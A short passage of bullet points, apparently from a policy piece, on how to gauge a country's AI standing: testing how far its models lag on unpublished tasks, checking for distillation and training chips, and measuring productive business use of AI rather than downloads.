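- **How far its models lag on new, unpublished tasks.** The same testers should run every model on a set-up they have checked, and report the gap in months or in odds of success. They should also look for signs of distillation and find out which chips trained each model, because a country may not be able to repeat the result without foreign help.
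- **Productive use across the economy.** Surveys of firms and data on engineering skills are better evidence than downloads. A country can be months behind in models and still gain more from AI if its businesses use them well.
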